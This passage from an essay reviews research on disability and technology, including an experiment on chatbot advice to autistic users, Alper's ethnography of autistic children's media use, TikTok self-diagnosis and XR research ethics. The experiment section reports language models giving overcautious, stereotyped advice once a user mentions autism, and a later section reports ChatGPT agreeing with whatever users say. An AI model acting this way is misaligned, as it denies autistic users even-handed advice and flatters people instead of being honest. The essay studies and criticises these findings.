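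The report is less convincing on Ava, an app that transcribes conversations so that deaf people can follow them. The report objects that Ava treats deafness as a problem to solve, and rightly notes that many deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority. But a deaf person can be proud of signing and still want to know what a hearing colleague just said. D.K. signs fluently, yet she asked for a human captioner for her interview, and part of her complaint is that Intuit did not provide one.

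The remedies are the least developed part of the report. "Disability, Bias, and AI" recommends putting disabled people at the centre of the debate and letting people contest what a system decides about them and refuse an automated diagnosis. It also suggests learning from laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, but notes that applicants can rarely get the records they would need to prove that hiring software discriminated. It proposes no new rule and does not explain who would enforce one. That is forgivable in a report on a one-day workshop, but a company that wanted to act on it would have had to work out most of the details itself.

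### What later researchers found

The review by Wang and colleagues, presented at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, gives an idea of how far the field has come. They selected 76 publications from 2019 to 2023 on disability and harm from algorithms, and found 175 instances of harm, which they sorted into 48 patterns. In one of the studies, a wheelchair user's computer, which unlocked by face recognition, recognised the user's cat but usually failed to recognise the user unless they were out of the chair and on the floor.

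Three of the patterns, they argue, are specific to disability:

- People often cannot check the output of a system that stands in for one of their senses, as when a blind person relies on an automatic description of a photo.
- Organisations adopt cheap assistive technology too early and let it replace something better, such as a human interpreter.
- AI systems lend authority to the medical model.

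The first two findings go beyond the 2019 report's main argument, though the report touched on the second when it criticised replacing human captioners with software. The third is not fully independent of the 2019 report, which is among the publications reviewed and supplies the example. The counts also reflect what researchers chose to study. A third of the publications concern blind people or those with low vision, and only five mention neurodivergent people. A tenth of the harms involve hiring, benefits and other decisions about who gets what. Wang and colleagues attribute that share partly to their choice of journals and conferences that focus on individual users.

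A large experiment has since filled part of the gap on autism. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, change their advice when a user mentions being autistic. Caleb Wohn, who is autistic, explained the motive to Petrova (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*. At certain times growing up, Wohn would have found it "very tempting" to ask advice from something that was not a person and seemed objective.

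The researchers took 12 common stereotypes about autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each. For "introverted", colleagues invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to go. Six models then produced 120 variations for each stereotype. To check that the dilemmas involved the traits, the researchers had the user claim either the trait or its opposite. The advice changed in 64 of the 72 pairings of model and stereotype. In the main test, the user either said "I am autistic", in one of five wordings, or did not mention autism. The models answered every version ten times, for a total of 345,000 responses.

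Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 pairings. The models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, avoid confrontations, stay home from dates and stick with what they knew. The largest effect was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recommended declining a social invitation 74.4 percent of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5 percent otherwise. Across the six models, a recommendation to decline became about 2.4 times as likely. Mentioning autism made little difference in dilemmas about honesty or intelligence.

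Stereotypes explain only part of this. Across the dilemmas, the effect of autism on a model's advice correlated only weakly with the effect of introversion, with averages between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. The correlation should have been stronger if the models simply treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted". Wohn and colleagues suspect that the models also treat autism as a medical problem and tailor their advice to assumptions about what an autistic person wants to hear.

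The result unexpectedly supports the 2019 argument about categories. Treviranus's friend was in danger because the models predicted that she would move like the average wheelchair user. Here the models had the right category, and this led them to answer as if they were addressing an average autistic person. One person interviewed for the study said that such a system "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

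Wohn interviewed 11 autistic adults about the results, and they disagreed, sometimes about the same answer. When a model advised against asking someone out, one participant was furious and another thought it made sense. One "really appreciated" the caution and preferred not to be pushed towards burnout. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Only one would not mention their autism to a chatbot, while most still would, partly because the answers became more specific.

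Several people judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's explanation for it. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending and was surprised that it focused on the autistic person's comfort. This is a little worrying, because a model can write a considerate explanation for advice it gives to nearly every autistic user.

The percentages are not a reliable description of chatbots today, because the six models date from 2024 and 2025 and the researchers forced them to pick one of two options, whereas a real chatbot can ask how tired the user is. There is also no correct answer to whether a tired person should go for drinks. But the experiment shows that three words about a diagnosis could reverse a model's usual advice, and a user who sees only one answer cannot notice this. One participant suggested asking every question twice, with and without mentioning autism, and comparing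 the answers. That would work, but autistic users would have to do the checking themselves.

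## Autistic young people, recommendation algorithms and headsets

The stereotypes that shaped some of the chatbots' advice are much older than chatbots. In 1959 the child psychologist Bruno Bettelheim wrote in *Scientific American* about Joey, a "mechanical boy" who, by his account, talked like a robot and drew himself as a machine. Critics have since accused Bettelheim of abusing patients and making up parts of his research, but the idea that autistic children prefer machines to people has lasted. Alper's third book, *Kids Across the Spectrums* (2023), opens with Joey. In Northeastern University's *A new book shatters stereotypes about autism and technology* (2023), she described the book as a response to three myths: that technology inherently harms autistic children, that they are naturally great at it, and that it makes children autistic.

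### Sixty children in two cities

The book is an ethnography, a study based on long observation of people, and conversation with them, in their own surroundings. Alper worked in Los Angeles in 2013 and 2014 and in Boston from 2016 to 2020, studying more than 60 children aged 3 to 13 from nearly 60 families she found through parent groups and word of mouth. She interviewed parents and children, watched the children use media, and went back to many families a year or more later. Martin (2025) notes in a review, *Meryl Alper, Kids Across the Spectrums*, that the children could also ask her questions. Because autism research has often neglected girls, poorer families and children of colour, Alper chose families that were as varied as possible. Half of the children were white, and 40 percent had some difficulty with speech.

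Three brothers who live in public housing near Boston show how much autistic children can differ within one family. Clayton, who is eight and has many autistic traits, talks a lot, plays games on Roblox and watches YouTube lessons on drawing Pokémon characters. Kahlil, who is seven and has an autism diagnosis, speaks very little and uses a speech device at school. At home he spends hours walking around the apartment with music playing on his mother's iPhone, staying near his brothers while they play but not joining in. He is not obviously avoiding them, although the university's article calls this a solitary pleasure. With three boys in the apartment, though, he may not have much choice about being near them. Orion, the youngest, also has an autism diagnosis, and his interests differ from both his brothers'.

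Alper sorts what she saw into three themes. The first, cultural belonging, covers identity and learning, including whether children recognise themselves in the characters they watch. Some rarely can, and Alper writes of children's programmes that "it is almost as if autistic girls of color do not exist". The second is social relationships. In the building game Minecraft, a child can take a role in a group and learn ways of talking to other children that also work away from the screen. The third, physical embodiment, concerns the senses and emotions. One girl found *Daniel Tiger*, a gentle cartoon for preschoolers, too intense because she felt the characters' ups and downs so strongly, and *Sesame Street* suited her better.

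According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Kids Across the Spectrums*, autistic children's use of technology is "not radically different" from that of other children. Alper attributes much of the remaining difference to their circumstances. Many have few recreational programmes, live in unsafe neighbourhoods or struggle to get therapy. In a passage quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *Shattering Stereotypes About Autism and Technology*, she writes that these inequalities "spill directly over into autistic children's media habits". This develops the suggestion in her first book that screens often fill time that was already empty.

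Sixty children are enough to refute a claim about all autistic children, and the girl who couldn't bear *Daniel Tiger* is alone a counterexample to Joey. Alyssa Hillary Zisk, an autistic researcher who uses a speech device part of the time, told Northeastern that the book should also dispel the idea that autistic people can't appreciate fiction. But the sample can't show how common anything is, and families who belong to parent groups are probably more involved than most. Alper recruited families because they had an autistic child, so the comparison with other children has even less support from her fieldwork and must rest largely on other people's research.

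The same goes for half of the book's main claim, which Alper puts most plainly in the slides of a later talk, *Reconsidering the "Social" Uses of Media for Neurodivergent Youth*. She argues that media give these children ways to be social on terms that suit them, but also expose them to situations with "disproportionate potential for harm". Platforms give them little protection, she says, and they struggle to get help from adults. Minecraft is good evidence for the first half of the claim. The fieldwork can also show how a child gets bullied online, but showing that the potential for harm is "disproportionate" requires a comparison.

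Surveys have linked autistic people's social media use to both benefits and risks. Skafle, Gabarron and Nordahl-Hansen (2024), in *Social media shaping autism perception and identity*, summarise two studies. In one, of 44 autistic American teenagers, those who used social media had better friendships. In the other, of 78 autistic European adults, heavy users were at greater risk of cyberbullying. Neither study shows whether social media use caused the difference. The second included only autistic people, so it cannot show whether they are at greater risk than non-autistic people.

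Reviewers liked the book. Li (2024), in *Book review of Kids Across the Spectrums*, praised its diverse sample, and Martin admired Alper's refusal to present autism as one uniform experience. Martin's main reservation is that the book could engage more with nonspeaking autistic people and with families who do not speak English. Kasnitz made a similar objection to *Giving Voice*, but it matters more here because Alper set out to include children like Kahlil. Martin credits her with acknowledging the gap and citing nonspeaking autistic authors, which helps, although their work can't show what Kahlil thinks about while he walks around with his music.

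### How a feed can suggest a diagnosis

The children in the book were diagnosed early or had parents who were seeking a diagnosis. Many autistic people are diagnosed late or never, and girls and children of colour tend to wait longer than white boys. Casey, a transgender girl in the book, was diagnosed at two, when she still presented as male. Her mother suspects that she got help sooner because the clinicians thought she was a boy.

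People who have trouble getting an autism diagnosis often discuss it on TikTok. Alper studied these discussions with Jessica Rauchberg, Ellen Simpson, Josh Guberman and Sarah Feinberg, in an article published online in 2023 and in an issue of *New Media & Society* in 2025. They analysed 89 videos with common autism hashtags, such as #actuallyautistic, and 847 comments on them. Some people described getting a diagnosis, and some had diagnosed themselves before going to a clinic. Others debated whether they needed an official diagnosis to call themselves autistic. An official diagnosis can get a student extra time in an exam, which a self-diagnosis usually can't. But Alper points out in Northeastern University's *Is TikTok helping autistic people self-diagnose?* that either can help people make sense of their lives so far.

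The article's main idea is "platformed diagnosis". TikTok's "For You" page selects videos based on each user's activity in the app and the people in their network. Suppose a teenager watches a video about autism to the end. The app shows her more of them, and she begins to wonder whether she is autistic. She reads the comments and compares her childhood with those of strangers. She then spends longer on such videos, so the app shows her still more. Her beliefs about herself and the app's recommendations influence each other. Alper adds that users may notice this and start to wonder how the algorithm categorizes them, and whether to behave differently to change what it shows them.

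A viewer may take the twentieth video as further confirmation that she is autistic, when the app may have chosen it only because she watched the first. Many of the videos are also inaccurate. Skafle and colleagues cite an analysis of 133 of the most-viewed TikTok videos offering information about autism, which classed 27 percent as accurate, 41 percent as inaccurate and the rest as overgeneralised. But people who keep watching videos about autism may well be more likely than average to be autistic. A feed full of such videos could then reveal that a person is autistic before they have told anyone or worked it out themselves, a problem Alper's team calls "outing".

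Posts and comments are good evidence of how people talk about the feed, but not of why TikTok showed anyone a particular video. The sample also probably misses people who watched the same videos and concluded that they were not autistic, since they have little reason to post under #actuallyautistic. So the study explains how a feed and a person's self-image could reinforce each other, but not how often this leads people to the wrong conclusion.

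Alper refuses to call the result good or bad for young people overall, and wants a discussion of self-diagnosis that isn't "panic-driven". Her position is reasonable given this evidence. Skafle and colleagues interviewed 12 autistic adults in Norway, who used social media despite considering it unreliable because they found official health websites inadequate. One woman recalled that after her diagnosis the only autistic person she could think of was Rain Man, and that she found others on YouTube. Some participants also found the online discussions aggressive and felt shut out of them.

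Still, a wrong label can do harm, because someone who mistakes an eating disorder (ED) for an autistic habit may go without treatment. Alper lists a follow-up study, not yet published, whose title begins "actually an ED and not just a quirky aspect of autism".

### From the feed to ChatGPT

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, cite platformed diagnosis as background to their study of autistic people who use ChatGPT. They do not test the idea, but some of their material suggests that something similar could happen in conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot has no feed, so the user usually has to bring up autism first. It can then answer questions about the user's own life, and it tends to agree with the user.

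The researchers searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, and found 6,013. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove irrelevant posts, which left 3,984. Two researchers checked its output on a sample of 162 posts. The lead author then sorted the posts by theme and discarded those about somebody else, such as an autistic husband.

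They found four benefits:

- **Getting started.** Users who could not begin a task typed in everything they had to do and asked ChatGPT to put it in order.
- **Calming down.** One person typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and wrote that "it HELPED". Others liked having a listener they could not offend or wear out.
- **Translating.** Users asked what an ambiguous message meant, or had ChatGPT soften their own. One had contacted a colleague three times in a week and got only a vague answer about "later", and ChatGPT turned the angry reply into a polite request to take the lead.
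- **Understanding themselves.** Some recognised their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's answers. One had it write a questionnaire from the official diagnostic criteria and came away certain of being autistic.

The last example is the closest to platformed diagnosis, and it also illustrates one of the three risks, which Ma and colleagues call "reinforcing delusional thinking". The term is too strong for the evidence they quote. Users warn one another that ChatGPT agrees with whatever people tell it, and someone persuaded it to describe itself as "autism-adjacent", but none of the quoted posts describes a person losing touch with reality.

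The second risk, which has better support, is that autistic people who want relief from "masking", or hiding their autistic traits to fit in, may end up doing more of it, with less effort each time. Many find masking exhausting, and ChatGPT can do part of it for them. One user relied on it more and more until they could not send an email without it, and described the result as "the ultimate masking", with algorithms talking to people through them. The third risk is a conflict of conscience. Some users found ChatGPT helpful but gave it up because of its effects on the environment or on artists.

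The sample consists of people who write fluently online, so it leaves out most of the people Martin wanted to hear more from. The researchers acknowledge this and say they could not verify who was autistic or whether ChatGPT had written some of the posts. They identified 239 codes, or kinds of comment, about benefits and 50 about risks, but this doesn't show that the benefits are larger, because a code can stand for one post or for hundreds.

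To keep users from becoming dependent, they suggest that a chatbot should make people outline a task before it helps. This could undo the first benefit for someone who turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't outline the task. A more attractive proposal is for software to explain to the recipient that a blunt message is meant honestly, so that the autistic person isn't the only one who has to adapt.

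### What children and parents think of headsets

Alper has recently asked young people about extended reality (XR), which most of them do not yet use every day. XR uses a headset or glasses to replace what a person sees (virtual reality) or add to it (augmented reality). In 2024 her team at Northeastern interviewed 21 neurodivergent children aged 8 to 13 online and held focus groups with 12 parents and clinicians. The children and adults watched videos of imagined future uses, such as a class visiting dinosaurs in virtual reality, and discussed what would be right or wrong about them.

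Pak, Alper and colleagues (2025) report in *Risks, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for XR Use by Neurodivergent Youth* that the children and the adults agreed on a good deal. Both worried that virtual reality could be addictive or cut people off from the real world, and both liked the idea of spending time in it with friends and family. They differed more over who should be in charge. Some children wanted to make their own decisions and learn from the consequences. The full article on the interviews is titled "Someone who has ADHD or someone who has autism should make the rules". The adults usually answered "it depends". They could see a headset helping one child, while another who does not notice hunger or tiredness might stay in it too long.

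Eileen McGivney, who worked on both studies, had expected the parents to be more sceptical. She told Toczauer, in *How Do Parents and Clinicians View XR for Neurodivergent Children?*, that they quickly thought of uses for their own children. A school trip to a crowded museum can be close to a nightmare for a child with nowhere to retreat to, but a child on a virtual trip can take the headset off. The real museum would still be better for some children, and McGivney concluded that the choice has to suit the child.

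She also found that some parents who owned headsets did not know they could show the child's view on the television. She suggests that child mode should do this automatically, so that a parent can ask who the child is talking to. This is a simple and sensible protection for an eight-year-old, but it conflicts with what some of the children asked for, because a 13-year-old may not want a private conversation with a friend shown on the living-room screen.

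All of this evidence is about imagined uses. It is good evidence of what families hope for and fear, and of questions designers should ask, but a child who approves of a virtual field trip shown in a video might feel sick after ten minutes of one in a headset.

### Rules for research, and Meta's money

The interviews contributed to a set of rules for researchers who study children and XR. Teams at six American universities consulted more than 200 children and more than 200 adults, met for three days in June 2025 to agree on a text, and then commissioned a survey of 2,000 parents and professionals to check it. Two researchers at the University of Iowa wrote the first draft, and Alper is the third named author.

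The preliminary report by Hourcade, Gilhoi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Ethics Guidelines for Extended Reality Studies Involving Children*, is dated December 2025 and uses the first 1,298 survey responses. The final version by Hourcade and colleagues has "March 2025" on its cover, but it must be later than the preliminary report because it describes the June meeting, the completed survey and papers due to appear in 2026. The cover date is probably a mistake for March 2026.

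Both versions divide the rules into things researchers "must" do, "should" do and "should consider". The biggest change for disabled children concerns how researchers treat them during a study, for example by telling them clearly what will happen and watching closely for motion sickness. Using procedures that work well for disabled children went from a "should" in December to a "must" in the final version, which also requires the practices to be evidence-based. But including disabled children at all is still only something researchers "should consider", and a team that leaves them out would only have to explain its approach.

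The rules on data are strict and bear most directly on AI. A headset can record how a child moves, looks and sounds. Researchers must not use such data to build models of a child's face, body or voice unless they disclose it, use the model for nothing else and can erase it completely on request. They must also keep outsiders from getting data that would allow someone to build such models. Read literally, that would rule out any headset that sends such recordings to its manufacturer, but another rule is only that researchers "should" disclose what the device sends. The guidelines don't resolve this conflict. They apply to research, so a company selling a headset to families can ignore them.

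One such company, Meta, which makes the Quest headsets, helped pay for Alper's part of the work. Her CV lists two gifts from Meta's Reality Labs Research. The first, for 2023 to 2025, was $80,000 to explore the ethics of XR for neurodivergent children. The second, for 2025 to 2026, is $114,000 for a project called "XR Form Factor, AI, and Neurodivergent Children". She describes each as an "Unrestricted Gift", which normally means the donor attaches no conditions about results or publication.

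That is a real safeguard, though Meta can still decide whether to give again. The findings do not obviously favour Meta, and Pak and colleagues disclose the funding and warn that companies may have goals that conflict with those of neurodivergent children. If the funding had an influence, it more likely affected the choice of question, because a consortium that asks how to study children in headsets ethically has already assumed that somebody will study them.

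### The 2026 talk

The slides that set out the book's claim about harm are from a talk Alper gave in 2026 at a summit held by the organisation Lives in the Balance. The talk's full title ends with "in the AI Age", a phrase that was not in the similar title of a talk she gave in November 2024. The 2026 slides mention AI only in the title. They draw on the fieldwork for *Kids Across the Spectrums*, which ended in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

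Some of Alper's argument could also apply to chatbots. She describes many neurodivergent children as "savvy curators" who assemble a mix of media that lets them reach other people comfortably. She asks designers for online spaces that support these children and let them choose when to connect and when to withdraw, and she objects to classing every use of technology as either social or antisocial. One person in the study by Ma and colleagues took difficult feelings to ChatGPT to avoid overburdening the people they loved. On Alper's view, it would be hasty to call this a retreat from other people, since it may be how this person maintains those relationships.

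But this is an inference from slides about games, videos and friendships between children. A friend in Minecraft can get bored, disagree or log off, and a chatbot that tends to agree gives a child much less practice in dealing with that. The fieldwork ended before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot show how much this matters. Alper's second project for Reality Labs, which has AI in its title, is more likely to provide evidence.
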